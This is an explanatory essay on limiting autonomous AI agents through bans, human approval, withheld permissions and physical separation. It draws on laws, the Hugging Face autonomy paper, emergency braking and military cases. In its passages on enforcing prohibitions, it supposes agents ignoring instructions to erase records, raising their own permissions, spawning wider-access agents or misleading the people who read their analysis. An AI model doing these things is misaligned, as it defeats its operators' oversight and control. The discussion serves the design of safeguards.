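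U.S. states have begun to prohibit AI from making particular types of decisions alone. California adopted its ban on AI-only firing decisions in 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025. Under such a ban, a manager could still confirm whatever the software recommends.

California has also required since January 2025 that a licensed physician or other qualified clinician make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas went further that year and barred companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Neither law stops software from approving a request. This follows the same logic as setting different thresholds for errors of different severity, since a wrongful denial can harm a patient's health, while paying for a treatment by mistake costs the insurer money.

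If a legislature requires human approval but sets no conditions for the review, the approval may add very little, and the system may in effect still act on its own. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) found that doctors at one American insurer used an algorithm to help deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The insurer disputed the account.

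### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, propose a much broader ban in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use or, higher still, which steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

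"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that risks to people grow as they hand over more control. A false statement by a chatbot misleads a reader, but an agent can act on its own false statement, pass it to other systems and expose private data. An agent that can write any code can also get around the limits its developers intended. To show the value of human control, the paper cites the false alarm of 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The paper finds many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, and recommends agents that leave people some control.

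In terms of the three-way rule, they claim that the last step towards autonomy adds expected loss and almost no gain *B*. This is plausible for an agent with unrestricted access, but their scale ranks agents by what they can do, not by where they run. A coding agent that writes and runs programs in an isolated workspace is at the top level, though it can destroy little except its own work. Restricting agents' access may therefore achieve much of what a ban on development would, and developers could apply such restrictions to agents that already exist.

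Prohibiting AI execution makes sense only if the alternative is better, and for work that someone has to do anyway, this depends on how well people do it. The bulk erasure was a bad idea because the company could keep the data. But suppose the law requires the erasure. If an employee who carries it out makes the same 50-million-dollar error once in 500 times, prohibition has an expected cost of 100,000 dollars, compared with 50,000 for the agent alone and 5,100 for the agent with approval, including the cost of the review.

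Another reply is that bans prevent benefits, including some nobody has discovered yet. If an agent could safely handle refunds worth 100,000 dollars a year to a company, each year of needless prohibition costs the company that amount. The loss is easy to overlook because no one reports the work an agent could have done. But this reply is strongest for actions with limited losses, because a company can lift a prohibition later but can't undo a catastrophic error. The remaining reply is that people can die while an agent waits for a person.

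### When requiring approval is the dangerous choice

An automatic emergency brake detects an obstacle and stops the car if the driver does not react. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the system brakes at once, the car stops with 8 metres to spare. If the system needed the driver's approval first and the driver took 1.5 seconds to give it, the car would cover 21 metres in that time and hit the pedestrian at full speed, even though the driver had made the right decision.

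Requiring a driver to approve emergency braking adds a review without any of its benefits. Prohibiting automatic braking would be better, because the driver would at least be watching the road instead of a prompt, but it would give up a large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, found that automatic braking combined with a collision warning cuts crashes into the vehicle ahead by about half. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to be able to brake in an emergency without the driver's approval.

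Automatic emergency braking can stop a car for a shadow, and the car may then be hit from behind. Letting it act without approval is still acceptable because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed pedestrian, the system can only brake, and engineers can test this one function on a track thousands of times. Those tests would not show that an AI agent with general control of a car is safe to act on its own.

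The need for speed alone therefore does not justify letting a system act on its own. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain supervised defences from senior approval if they respond to sudden attacks and target objects such as incoming missiles, which leave no time for discussion. But in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Because a missile fired needlessly usually kills someone and needless braking rarely does, air defence requires far better evidence about *p* than a brake does, although the time pressure is similar.

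The Pentagon applied the argument about delay to drone defences in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system. This is sound if they estimate both risks with the same care. But they may give delay too much weight, because everyone sees the loss when a drone gets through, while the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft remains an estimate until one is hit.

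### Withholding the permission or giving an instruction

A company can enforce a prohibition by telling the agent not to do something or by making it unable to. Suppose an agent is told never to erase records in bulk, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disregarding this each time erasing would help with its task. With 1,000 such occasions a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one forbidden erasure. If the agent's database account lacks permission to erase, the same lapse produces an error message. This also works when an attacker has taken over the agent, because the permission check does not depend on the agent's intentions. Sahoo likewise wants restrictions on a military agent to be enforced outside it, where its planning cannot affect them.

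Withholding a permission takes more than removing a button. The company has to close the other routes to the same result:

- The agent must not be able to change its own permissions, use an administrator's password or create a second agent with wider access.
- The restriction has to cover overwriting too, because replacing 10,000 records with blanks is as bad as deleting them.
- Staff must not be able to grant the permission in the middle of a task, since that would turn the prohibition into approval.

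Under a prohibition, the agent may still advise, so it can write the erasure command and ask an employee to run it. If the employee does so without checking, the result is the same as if the agent had run it. The company can reduce this risk by permitting very few people to run the command and requiring them to establish from their own sources that the erasure is needed, as the *SCHUFA* judgment would suggest for decisions about people.

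Physical separation is the strictest form of prohibition. Pravda.Ru describes a proposal for nuclear command that would connect computers running analytical AI to command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let data pass in one direction. An AI system behind such a device can't send commands to the launch equipment by that route. It could still mislead the people who read its analysis, so they also need warning data that doesn't pass through the AI system.

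Instructions remain useful when a forbidden act has no separate permission that a company could withhold. For example, a company can't let an agent write emails without also giving it the ability to insult a customer. The company has to rely on instructions and filters to prevent such acts, which is acceptable only if a mistake would do little harm. Otherwise, it should withhold the whole tool.

### What evidence should lift a prohibition?

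Evidence for lifting a prohibition has to address the reason for it, which in the bulk erasure example was expected loss. To show by testing alone that erasure with approval is worthwhile, the company would need about 150,000 error-free trials, enough to establish by the rule of three that fewer than 1 erasure in 50,000 is wrong. Autonomous execution would need an error rate below 1 in 450,000, which takes about 1.35 million error-free trials. Alternatively, the company could keep a separate copy of the data that brings the cost of an error below 1 million dollars. A few successful restorations of the whole table within the recovery window would justify approval much sooner.

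If the action was prohibited because nobody could establish *p*, the agent can first make proposals while people continue to decide and act without seeing them. The company compares the proposals with people's decisions and investigates each difference, since the person may be the one who is wrong. If the action was prohibited because review was poor, the company needs a catch rate measured in realistic tests. A new prompt design or a promise that reviewers will be careful is not enough.

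Where pressure was the concern, the procedure for granting an exception matters as much as the evidence for it. The people who want the exception should not decide on it, and the required evidence should be set before the results are known. The Pentagon's drone memo allows interim and time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. A time limit is a useful safeguard if the permission ends automatically and someone has to argue for renewing it, but it achieves little if the permission continues until someone objects.

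A lifted prohibition should return when the evidence for lifting it no longer fits the system or its use. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. A company could adapt this list for its agent, with a new model version, a new kind of record or a new method of fraud as the triggers.

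If a prohibition rests on the claim that a person must make the decision, no number of successful trials can justify lifting it. To allow social scoring or the prediction of crime from a person's profile, EU legislators would have to change their view of how the state may treat people. That is a question for voters and parliaments, and a developer's test results can inform only the part about accuracy.
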